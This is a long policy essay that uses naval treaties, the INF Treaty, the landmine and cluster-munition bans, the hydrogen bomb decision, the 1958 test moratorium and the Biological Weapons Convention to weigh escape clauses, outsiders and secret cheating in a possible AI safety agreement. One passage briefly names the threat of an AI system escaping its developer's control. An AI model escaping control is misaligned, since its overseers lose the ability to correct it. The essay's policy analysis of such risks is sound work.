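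The three largest naval powers all wanted to save money in 1922. Britain's economy had shrunk by 9.7% the year before (Maurer and Maurer, 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*), and Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw no chance of winning a race against American shipyards. Many of his officers took the Washington treaty's five-to-three ratio as an insult. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes how their opposition grew until it split the Japanese navy over the London treaty. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934, and the Washington treaty ended on 31 December 1936.

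Japan also walked out of the talks on a successor, so only the United States, Britain and France signed the London treaty of 1936. The treaty didn't limit the total size of a fleet, so members could build as many battleships as they could pay for. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for each battleship and required members to share the details of a new ship at least four months before they started building it.

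Britain then spent two years signing up other naval powers, and had to make concessions. The Soviet Union insisted on exempting its Pacific fleet from the limits, and Britain agreed once it was clear that Japan would not join. Japan's absence thus weakened the limits on the Soviet Union, which did join.

Japan laid the keel of the battleship Yamato on 4 November 1937, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020). The ship had 18-inch guns and displaced about 65,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty limit. Japan kept this secret so well that in October 1942 American naval intelligence still put the ship at 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns, according to NavWeaps.

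### The escape clauses

The 1936 treaty had one escape clause for gun size and another for ship size. Battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, but the limit would rise automatically to 16 if any of the Washington powers had failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Early that year Japan was the only major naval power still opposed, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches.

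The United States could still change its next battleships, the North Carolina class, to 16-inch guns. Britain had moved first under the agreed limit and had already ordered 14-inch guns for its King George V class, so it was stuck with the weaker guns.

The clause on size left more to each member's judgment. If an outsider authorised or built a ship above the limits, any member could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the others exactly what it planned, consult them about keeping the increase small, and wait three months. Hall (1982) writes in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* that the safeguarding clauses seemed to offer loopholes "big enough to steam a battleship through".

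The members struggled to show that they had grounds to use the clause. On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its building plans, and Japan declined to answer. A month later Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, wanted to invoke the clause but conceded in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. Yamato had by then been under construction for four months. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull relied on the refusal itself, arguing that since Japan would give no information, the members had no alternative but to accept the reports of larger ships.

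Hull wanted no upper limit and threatened to act alone if the talks dragged on, while Britain wanted a low limit. On 30 June 1938 the United States, Britain and France settled on 45,000 tons, and Britain announced that it would stay at 40,000 for the present, according to Hansard (1938), the record of debates in Parliament. Japan had laid Yamato's keel nearly eight months earlier. Work on the Iowa, the first American ship of the new size, began in June 1940, and it entered service in February 1943, 14 months after Yamato.

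Germany signed a parallel protocol with Britain on the same day in June. A clause that the Americans had invoked because of Japan therefore also let Germany build bigger battleships, which worried Britain and France far more. An AI safety agreement could go wrong in the same way if it released all members from their obligations to one another once a foreign rival exceeded the agreement's limits.

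Invoking the clause also gave Japan an argument for building bigger ships, though it was already building one. In April 1938 *Navy Strength*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, quoted Japanese naval circles as regretting the American decision and warning that Japan might have to build bigger ships in reply.

An escape clause can also go unused when a member has good reason to invoke it. Article 21 of the 1930 treaty let a member that felt threatened by an outsider's new ships raise its own tonnage, and the other members could then raise theirs in proportion. France and Italy, which weren't bound by the limits on smaller ships, built enough ships to weaken Britain's position in the Mediterranean. Hall finds that Britain still didn't invoke the clause because it feared upsetting its balance with the United States and Japan.

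### Whether the limits cost Britain and the United States ships

Both countries did lose battleships under the treaties. *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh, 1944) records that the United States scrapped 30 capital ships after 1922, 11 of them still under construction. Hall agrees that the treaty limit set the size of the fleets in this class. But Congress might not have paid for all 11 unfinished ships anyway, and Japan gave up new ships too.

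The limits explain much less about smaller warships, because the United States didn't build up to them. By the count of Walsh, a senator who had campaigned for a bigger navy, it laid down or funded 11 vessels between the Washington conference and the start of 1929, compared with 125 for Japan, 119 for France, 82 for Italy and 74 for Britain. Walsh gives the impression that the country was neglecting its navy. That is a little unfair, since the United States still had a large stock of destroyers and submarines from the First World War, though no treaty stopped it from replacing them.

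For years, American law was stricter than the treaties. In 1934 Franklin Roosevelt signed a bill that approved building up to treaty strength, but it contained no money for ships, as he explained in his *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill* (1934). In 1936 Congress funded two new battleships on condition that another treaty member started building first, according to a later announcement by Roosevelt reproduced in the online archive ibiblio. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in 1930, blamed "Congress and the President, supported by the public", for the failure to build more ships, in a memoir quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). Stimson had an interest in defending the treaty, but the numbers support his account.

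Costlow (2022), a critic of the treaties, argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that they discouraged building even where they allowed it. Congress saw little point in paying for ships that the next conference might abolish, and British politicians felt the same about aircraft carriers. Hall, who is more sympathetic to the treaties, found the same effect in the British records. The Treasury used each coming conference as a reason to postpone orders, and Britain cut its cruiser programme in 1927 and 1929 partly as a bargaining gesture.

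Costlow also argues that the Washington treaty mostly confirmed cuts that the governments wanted anyway. This weakens his complaint, because a treaty that only ratified existing plans can't have left the navies with many fewer ships. Both claims can be true only if the treaties did their damage later, by making it easier to keep saving money after Japan had become a threat, which seems about right for 1931 to 1936.

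The longest-lasting loss was industrial capacity. With few orders in the 1920s, British yards closed or turned to merchant ships, and Vickers-Armstrong became the only supplier of heavy guns and armour. When Britain wanted to rearm, it no longer had the yards and factories to do so quickly. American yards suffered less and began rearmament work earlier, in 1933.

After Japan left, the harm restraint did to the remaining members depended on how fast they changed course. Maurer and Maurer write that Roosevelt at first tried to tempt Japan back by holding down American building. This seems to have confirmed the Japanese navy's belief that the United States lacked the will to compete. Roosevelt later expanded building so much that on 7 December 1941 the US Navy had 343 warships in service and another 344 under construction, according to John Michael Barrett's *An Analysis of the Causal Factors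 Behind the United States Navy's Warship-Building*.

Three months before that date, a Japanese government paper had concluded that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. Japan chose to fight before that happened. A late surge by the stronger side can therefore be dangerous in itself, as in the race models where a hostile state gambles before its window closes. Costlow blames the treaties for part of Japan's window, but most of the delay came after Japan had given notice, when the members could have started preparing.

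Hall also finds one benefit in limiting a hostile power. The Anglo-German agreement of 1935 capped Germany's navy at 35% of Britain's. It did little to restrain Germany, whose shipyards could hardly have built more, but Hall thinks it kept Britain from overestimating the threat and building battleships with money that went instead to the air force, which Britain badly needed in 1940.

### Missiles that only China could build

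The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. It banned all their ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. The treaty had no end date and no provision for adjusting the limits. Either party could leave after six months' notice if it thought extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

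China was free to build these missiles, and they suited its needs because they can reach American bases in Japan and Guam from Chinese territory and, in some versions, hit ships at sea. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate in April 2017 that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles and that about 95% of them would have broken the treaty if China had been a member. In 2020 the Pentagon counted more than 1,250 Chinese ground-launched missiles in the banned range, while the United States had none.

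Russia worried about China and its other neighbours before the United States did. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that countries near Russia were acquiring the kinds of missiles Russia had given up under the INF Treaty. That October, Russia and the United States invited other states to join the treaty, but none did. Joining would have required China to destroy most of its missile force without any new concession from the United States.

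Russia developed a cruise missile, the 9M729, that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014 and reported that Russia had begun deploying the missile by 2017. The NATO allies endorsed the finding of a violation in December 2018. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August, after 31 years in force.

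Some evidence suggests that the violation was mainly a pretext. John Bolton, the national security adviser at the time of the decision to withdraw, had argued in 2011 that the United States should leave the treaty unless it could be widened to include countries such as China. When President Trump announced the decision in October 2018, he said the United States would build the missiles unless both Russia and China agreed to stop. The day after the treaty ended, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place such missiles in Asia.

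But China had been building its missiles for two decades while the United States stayed in the treaty. The American notice cited only Russia's conduct, and the European allies were unlikely to support a withdrawal aimed at China. The treaty would probably have lasted some years longer if Russia had complied. Without China's missiles, the United States would have had more reason to spend longer pressing Russia to return to compliance. Russia's violation seems to have given the United States its grounds for leaving, and China's build-up seems to have given it a reason not to try very hard to stay. Costlow, who is generally sceptical of arms control, also attributes the treaty's end to the Russian violation.

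The limits weakened the United States less than one would expect from the missile counts, because the treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 2017 that American forces could meet their existing requirements while complying. Missiles on ships were an imperfect substitute, however, because ground launchers are cheaper than ships and harder to find.

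Leaving the treaty didn't immediately lead to a deployed weapon either. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended, using a type of missile it already used at sea. It first took a launcher of this kind to Asia more than four and a half years later, in April 2024, for an exercise in the Philippines.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does the same for weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. More than 160 states joined the first and more than 110 the second, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. The members of both treaties knew from the start that the largest military powers would stay out, and hoped to make the weapons so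 disreputable that outsiders would give them up too.

The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions restrained countries outside them to some extent while those countries had little need of the weapons. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the campaign against them, now lists about a dozen producers, including Russia and China. Legal trade in the mines has nearly stopped. The United States made no mines of this kind after 1997 and used almost none after the Gulf War of 1991. Its last manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, citing weak orders and a political climate that made it hard to get foreign sales approved.

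It is difficult to say how much of this the conventions caused. The United States banned exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the Ottawa Convention, and it had little use for static minefields in its later wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Textron case is better evidence of the conventions' influence, because campaigners had spent years pressing governments and banks to shun producers, and the company mentioned the political climate.

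The stigma against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions restrained states outside the treaties until one of them, Russia, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has since used both weapons on a large scale. Ukraine, which belongs to the Ottawa Convention but not to the cluster convention, has also fired cluster munitions. The United States began supplying them in July 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine in November 2024.

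Members then began to leave.

| State and convention | Notice given | In effect | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | Russia uses them, and Lithuania needs every means of defence |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Greater military threat from Russia and Belarus |
| Finland, mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Preparing for a long-term Russian threat with more varied defences |
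| Poland, mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Greater military threat from Russia and Belarus |

Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Ottawa Convention, and several members objected that the convention does not allow this. A state can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, the withdrawal takes effect only once the conflict ends. The drafters wanted the ban to hold when armies were most tempted to break it, but the rule means that a member worried about war has to leave early, in peacetime.

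A member of an arms treaty gives up its weapons as well as its legal freedom to use them. Finland joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. It had none left when it withdrew, so it has to buy or make new ones.

Still, about 160 states remain in the Ottawa Convention. A threatening neighbour makes withdrawal likely but not certain. Norway borders Russia but has stayed in, and its government argued that weakening the ban would make anti-personnel mines more acceptable everywhere. Its border with Russia is short and far from its main cities, and it had hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty.

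### What decided whether members stayed

In all three cases, each member cared about the outsiders that could hurt it. In 1938 France saw the same reports about Japan as the United States did, but wouldn't build bigger battleships unless another European power did first, because its rivals were Germany and Italy. Most members of the Ottawa Convention lost nothing when Russia stayed out, but the five that left in 2025 and 2026 all border Russia.

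Distance offers much less protection against AI. A foreign system that can break into computer networks, or one that escapes its developer's control, threatens a country on another continent as much as it threatens a neighbour. Few members of a safety agreement would therefore be as relaxed about a dangerous outsider as France was about Japan.

Members also tolerate an outsider more easily when the weapon wouldn't decide a war. Most countries have other ways to slow an army than mines, and the United States had missiles at sea. In 1922, governments believed battleships mattered more, and they accepted limits on them only when all the main rivals did. Aircraft and submarines later took over most of the battleship's work. American planes sank Yamato in April 1945 before it could do much damage with its huge guns. Freedom from the limits had led Japan to use scarce steel and labour on a ship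 that proved to be of little use.

Rivals might make that kind of mistake with AI, but a bloc can't count on it. If the most capable systems prove decisive, members will tolerate an outsider for about as long as the naval powers did. If good defences or wide access to older models matter more than a few months' lead at the frontier, the missile treaty is the better comparison, and the bloc could tolerate an outsider for years.

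The third difference between the treaties was whether members could loosen the limits without leaving. The 1936 treaty survived the discovery that Japan had probably exceeded its limits, because members could raise the limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000 and keep sharing information. It lasted until war broke out in 1939. The INF Treaty and the Ottawa Convention had no such option, so a country that wanted a few missiles for Asia or a minefield along one border had to leave altogether.

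Flexibility can also make a treaty ineffective. Hall thinks the naval agreements of the late 1930s had no effect on what their members built, because they forbade only what nobody wanted or was able to do. An AI agreement whose limits rose whenever an outsider moved ahead might last as well as those agreements did but restrain its members just as little. It would be more useful if the escape clause loosened only the limits on speed and kept the duties to test models, secure them and report incidents. Similarly, under the 1936 treaty, a member that exceeded the size limit still had to tell the others what it was building.

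### Where AI differs

AI advances much faster than shipbuilding, so a bloc that had slowed down would lose a lot of ground during the waiting periods in these treaties. The table shows how much it would lose to a rival working at full speed.

| Waiting period | Lead lost at three-quarters speed | Lead lost at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (1936 escape clause) | About 3 weeks | About 6 weeks |
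| 6 months (withdrawal from the INF Treaty or Ottawa Convention) | About 6 weeks | 3 months |
| 2 years (withdrawal from the Washington treaty) | 6 months | 1 year |

With an eight-month lead, a bloc at three-quarters speed would stay ahead through any of these notice periods. With a three-month lead, it would fall behind during two years' notice, and at half speed, six months' notice would use up the whole lead. The bloc would also lose ground before it noticed a rival's advance. Nearly eight months passed between the laying of Yamato's keel and the new limit, and a delay that long would take another four months off the lead of the slower bloc in the table.

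An AI company can respond to a rival far faster than a shipyard could. An American battleship took about three years to build, while a company that has capped its research can move chips back to it within days or weeks, provided it still has the chips and the staff. Britain lost its armour plants because nobody ordered armour for a decade. Under a cap on research like the one Larsen and Dean propose, companies would keep using their chips to serve customers, so the bloc would keep most of its capacity to speed up again.

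This depends on AI having a large civilian market, but that market also makes the limits harder to accept. Battleships only cost governments money, and finance ministers were among the strongest supporters of the 1922 treaty. Few voters lost anything when their army gave up mines. A limit on frontier AI takes revenue from some of the world's most valuable companies and useful products from their customers, so there would be domestic pressure to relax it even if no rival were cheating. Civilian use also makes it harder to define what the agreement covers, because the same model can write accounting software and plan a cyberattack, whereas a battleship was plainly a weapon.

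AI models also differ from warships and missiles in that they are easy to copy. When Japan built the battleship Yamato, only Japan had it. If an outsider publishes the weights of a powerful model, the bloc's members can download it the same afternoon, along with everyone else. They would lose little ground to that outsider, but would face the risks of the model being in many more hands. If the outsider keeps its model secret, inspectors could not confirm its destruction the way Americans and Soviets did when they watched each other destroy 2,692 missiles, because a copy may survive on another disk.

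Limits also push competition into whatever they leave out. Costlow notes that Japan responded to the battleship limits by taking the world lead in heavy cruisers, and the missile treaty left the United States and Russia free to improve their sea-based missiles. A cap on the computing power used in training would likewise encourage developers to improve algorithms and run finished models for longer. Those changes are much harder to measure than cruisers are to count, so an AI agreement would need revising more often than every five years or so, the interval between the naval conferences.

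The trigger of an escape clause matters more under these conditions. The 1936 treaty's escape clause for gun size required no intelligence about Japan, because it depended on a signature by a fixed date. The clause for ship size required proof, and the members had to rely on Japan's silence instead. An AI agreement could similarly release its members from a limit on speed if a named rival had not joined by a certain day, or refused to answer questions about its largest training runs. But laboratories keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons, so a clause that treated all silence as evidence of racing would take effect almost at once.

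The strongest reason to expect China to accept limits comes from Katō's reasoning in 1922. He told colleagues that even an unequal ratio helped Japan, because without one the Americans could build far more ships. For the same reason, an agreement that held the United States below what its much greater computing power allows might appeal to Chinese leaders. It would appeal less if they expected the Americans to slow down anyway, as Katō's successors expected of an isolationist Congress.

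## Unilateral restraint and secret cheating in weapons programmes

Japan and China were openly outside the limits on battleships and missiles. A state that holds back without knowing what its rival is doing has a harder problem. It gives up whatever advantage the weapon would have brought, and it may also lose time while it wrongly believes that the rival is holding back too. The cases of the hydrogen bomb, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and the ban on biological weapons make it possible to estimate these two losses separately.

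### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American officials. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Atomic bombs release energy by splitting heavy atoms (fission). A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms, and scientists expected it to be up to 1,000 times as powerful.

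None of the eight members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) who met that October supported an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but they objected that the weapon would be useful mainly for killing civilians on a vast scale. Six of them, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce it whatever the Soviet Union did. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge.

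The six argued that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union went ahead, because "reprisals by our large stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective". The committee also recommended more effort on battlefield atomic weapons and supported research on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. It therefore proposed restraint on one weapon while the rest of the American arsenal kept growing.

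The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) replied that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable", and that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing it. President Truman agreed. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the decisive meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, his advisers nodded, and he concluded that there was no choice. He announced the decision on 31 January 1950.

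The Soviet government had already ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, after the spy Klaus Fuchs delivered documents about early American research, according to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. Soviet leaders took the documents as a sign that the Americans might be making major advances, although the American work then had low priority. Truman's announcement seems to have added urgency. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* recounts that within four days a Soviet committee discussed how to speed up the project, and that a government resolution followed on 26 February.

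| Date | Country | Test | Explosive power (million tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first full-scale hydrogen device, too heavy to use as a weapon | 10 |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large fission bomb | 0.5 |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer cake", a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion | 0.4 |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a hydrogen bomb that aircraft could carry once adapted | 15 |
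| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First full hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 |

The United States was therefore three years ahead if one counts from Mike, and nearly 21 months ahead if one counts from Bravo.

### What a delay would have cost

Herbert York was the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government had set up to compete in designing the hydrogen bomb. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. He assumed that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs, detected the Soviet test of August 1953, and then started its own emergency programme.

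At the speed of the real programme, the United States would have tested a device like Mike in April 1956. York thought September 1955 was also possible, because computers had improved and the research on boosting would have provided useful data. In his "worst plausible" case, the Soviet bomb arrived when it really did, but his "most probable" date was 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists would not have learned from Mike that a much better design existed.

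| Course of events | First large American hydrogen explosion | First large Soviet one | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | Roughly 1 to 3 years |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | From 2 months ahead to 5 months behind |

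Restraint could thus have eliminated the United States' entire lead, but would probably not have left it far behind. York argued that a few months either way would not have mattered, since a country needs several years to turn a successful test into a large number of weapons. The United States had more factories to build them, and it already had King, which was slightly more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953. In *What If Truman Hadn’t Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, Wellerstein (2012) adds that in 1955 the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 200, as well as long-range bombers and bases near Soviet territory.

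The weakest part of York's reconstruction is the Soviet delay in his most probable case. He suggested that fallout from Mike might have helped Soviet designers. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) developed this idea in *The H-Bomb* with the physicist Hans Bethe. Bethe explained that the fallout showed the explosion had strongly compressed the fusion fuel, and that this compression was the key to the design. He also said that British scientists had learned the secret from Soviet fallout that the United States had given them.

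Soviet records released later suggest otherwise. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) finds that the layer cake probably led the designers to their own solution. The layer cake needed more compression than ordinary explosives could supply, so they thought of using an atomic bomb to compress it. Even after they had a working design, they did not know whether the American bombs used the same principle.

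The Soviet bomb might still have come later without the American tests. Holloway concludes that Truman's decision and the Mike and Bravo tests made the Soviet effort more urgent. *Research note*, an article in *International Security*, puts more weight on pressures inside the Soviet Union and notes that Soviet writers do not mention Truman's decision as a stimulus. On this evidence, York's worst plausible case looks at least as likely as the one he called most probable.

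York also assumed that American scientists would have found the right design on schedule. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found it in early 1951, while preparing tests for the emergency programme, and Bethe thought a series of accidents had led them to it. If the idea had come two years later than York assumed, the United States would have been about two years behind in his worst case. But a delay that long seems unlikely, because the Soviet designers reached the same idea by another route. The evidence that the Soviet designers didn't need Mike therefore supports York's claim that a capable American team could have caught up, though it weakens his claim about the Soviet delay.

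Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the Soviet Union would have given the United States time to catch up. Bundy calls this "almost surely nonsense" given the American stock of atomic bombs, but he objects to York's argument on political grounds. A president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered severe damage at home, even if the country was safe. A leader who slows AI research could suffer similar political damage if a foreign model takes first place on a benchmark, whatever the actual military balance.

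Most of the possible loss from American restraint would have come from not knowing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. According to Holloway, the United States had no information about it before August 1953. If American intelligence had learned of the Soviet resolution in February 1950, a government that had made its restraint conditional could have started its own programme almost as early as Truman did. The unconditional promise that the committee's majority wanted would have risked a greater loss, because the United States would have been bound by it even after discovering the Soviet programme.

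### The test ban that nobody proposed to Truman

Fermi and Rabi thought that a pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test. The committee had concluded that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it. Bundy argues that these two points made a ban on hydrogen bomb tests possible. Both countries could have continued theoretical research, and a violation would have been obvious. Nobody put this option to Truman. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the Second World War, urged the secretary of state to seek such a ban, which he later described as "self-policing", before Mike exploded, but the test already had too much support to stop.

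Soviet deception would have harmed the United States much less under a test ban than under the unilateral renunciation that York examined. The United States could have kept a design team at work and responded as soon as a Soviet test broke the agreement. The Soviet Union could still have prepared its test in secret, which would have given it some head start, but less than the three and a half years between Truman's decision and the layer cake.

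It is unclear whether Stalin would have accepted a ban. Andrei Sakharov, a central designer of the Soviet bomb who later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet leadership would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness, and pressed ahead in either case. This is strong evidence against the majority's hope that the American example would persuade Stalin. It is weaker evidence that he would have rejected a mutual ban, because in return he would have got an end to an American programme he believed was ahead of his own.

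### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had hydrogen bombs, and fallout from their tests was alarming the public. The Soviet Union announced in March that it would stop testing, just after finishing a large series. The United States and Britain went on testing through the summer, and the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. From early November all three stopped while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva.

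The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium on nuclear tests for 34 months from late 1958 without a treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government had said that it would not test unless the Western powers did. Any of the three could have restarted at any time, but large explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect, so none could expect to gain much from secret tests. Each also had reason to think that the others would follow if it resumed.

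France had not joined the testing moratorium and tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union complained that an ally of the United States was testing while it held back, but it did not resume its own tests for another 18 months. The moratorium therefore survived for a time despite testing by a new and much weaker nuclear power outside it.

No convincing evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union secretly carried out a large test during the moratorium. Small experiments were harder to rule out. Los Alamos secretly carried out several dozen in 1960 and 1961 to check that American warheads would not explode by accident. These experiments produced tiny amounts of nuclear energy, and the US government did not regard them as weapons tests.

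In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to resume nuclear testing, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he passed Khrushchev a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the United States, and that Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests. The government announced the decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb two days later. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the most powerful nuclear explosion in history, equivalent to about 50 million tons of TNT.

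The giant bomb was too heavy to be a practical weapon, but other tests were more useful. President Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had tested new designs and made substantial gains in weaponry. He feared that another series could give it a dangerous advantage if the United States made no further progress, though he did not say that it had already overtaken the United States. Kennedy was justifying his decision to resume tests in the atmosphere, so he had a reason to stress the Soviet gains.

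The moratorium probably weakened the United States little relative to the Soviet Union. The United States had carried out more than twice as many tests by the time both countries stopped, and the mutual halt helped to preserve that advantage. Soviet deception mainly deprived it of time to prepare. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but it did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union had restarted.

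Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He added that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. The Soviet government could order its laboratories to stay ready, but American scientists could move to other work. The longer a pause lasts, the more this difference may matter, even if neither side cheats.

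Negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban had stalled over underground tests. Distant instruments could not always distinguish small explosions from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the Americans wanted. The treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to the website sakharov.space, Sakharov persuaded Khrushchev to accept this compromise, but Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests as early as 1959. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to reach an agreement.

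The treaty reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, and neither France nor China signed. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the country kept its weapons laboratories strong, improved its ability to detect tests, and stayed ready to resume atmospheric testing. These conditions reduced the harm that Soviet cheating could do, because the United States would have needed less time to respond if the Soviet Union had broken the treaty in the way it ended the moratorium.

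### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. His advisers saw little military use for the weapons, whose effects depended on the weather and could harm the army that used them. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were cheap compared with nuclear ones, so poorer countries might have learned from a large American programme how to make a weapon of mass destruction.

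The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work on vaccines and other peaceful uses. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop medicines and vaccines but also worked on weapons. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people. They developed strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics, produced smallpox for use as a weapon, and built factories that could make anthrax by the ton in wartime. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist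 who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and assumed the American programme had merely become more secret. The renunciation was real, but without inspections it did not convince the Soviet scientists.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American experts found the explanation plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued after the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

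The programme stayed hidden for so long because it looked very much like permitted work. A fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a satellite photograph of the building doesn't show which. Researchers needed only small samples to keep a dangerous strain, and each researcher knew only part of the programme. Britain and the United States then handled Pasechnik's information mostly in private, partly because they did not want to weaken the reformist Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The discovery therefore did not immediately lead to a public accusation or a penalty.

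The Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage from the weapons. It never used them in a war against the West, and it could not use them as a deterrent while denying that it had them. The programme consumed money and scientific talent and killed Soviet citizens in Sverdlovsk. In a major war, however, the weapons could have killed enormous numbers of people, including in countries whose doctors had no treatment ready for the altered strains.

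The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, because it did not need them and kept its nuclear deterrent. Soviet deception could have done it far more harm. For years the United States prepared its defences without knowing what Soviet laboratories had made, and it avoided the consequences only because nobody used the weapons. Keeping its own biological weapons would not have protected Americans from that danger, but better intelligence might have led to more work on vaccines and treatments.

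### Which parts of AI resemble which case

A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a nuclear test site. It needs a lot of land, electricity and cooling, which is partly why Epoch AI could estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from outside. The work inside is easier to conceal, as it was in a Soviet vaccine factory. Suppose a rival promised to limit research to 15% of its computing power but secretly used 64%, the shares in Larsen and Dean's example. The buildings would look the same, and by the square-root rule its research would run about twice as fast as promised. Knowing the capacity of a rival's data centres therefore puts a limit on how much it could gain by cheating, but detecting the cheating would require ways to check what the chips are doing.

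The moratorium is the best comparison for a cap on research in data centres that keep running. A rival could return to full speed with little preparation that spies might notice, and the regulated bloc could respond almost as quickly. Commercial work would keep many engineers in practice, whereas Kennedy's weapons scientists had no comparable work during their pause. But the researchers who design new frontier models might leave if they had little to do.

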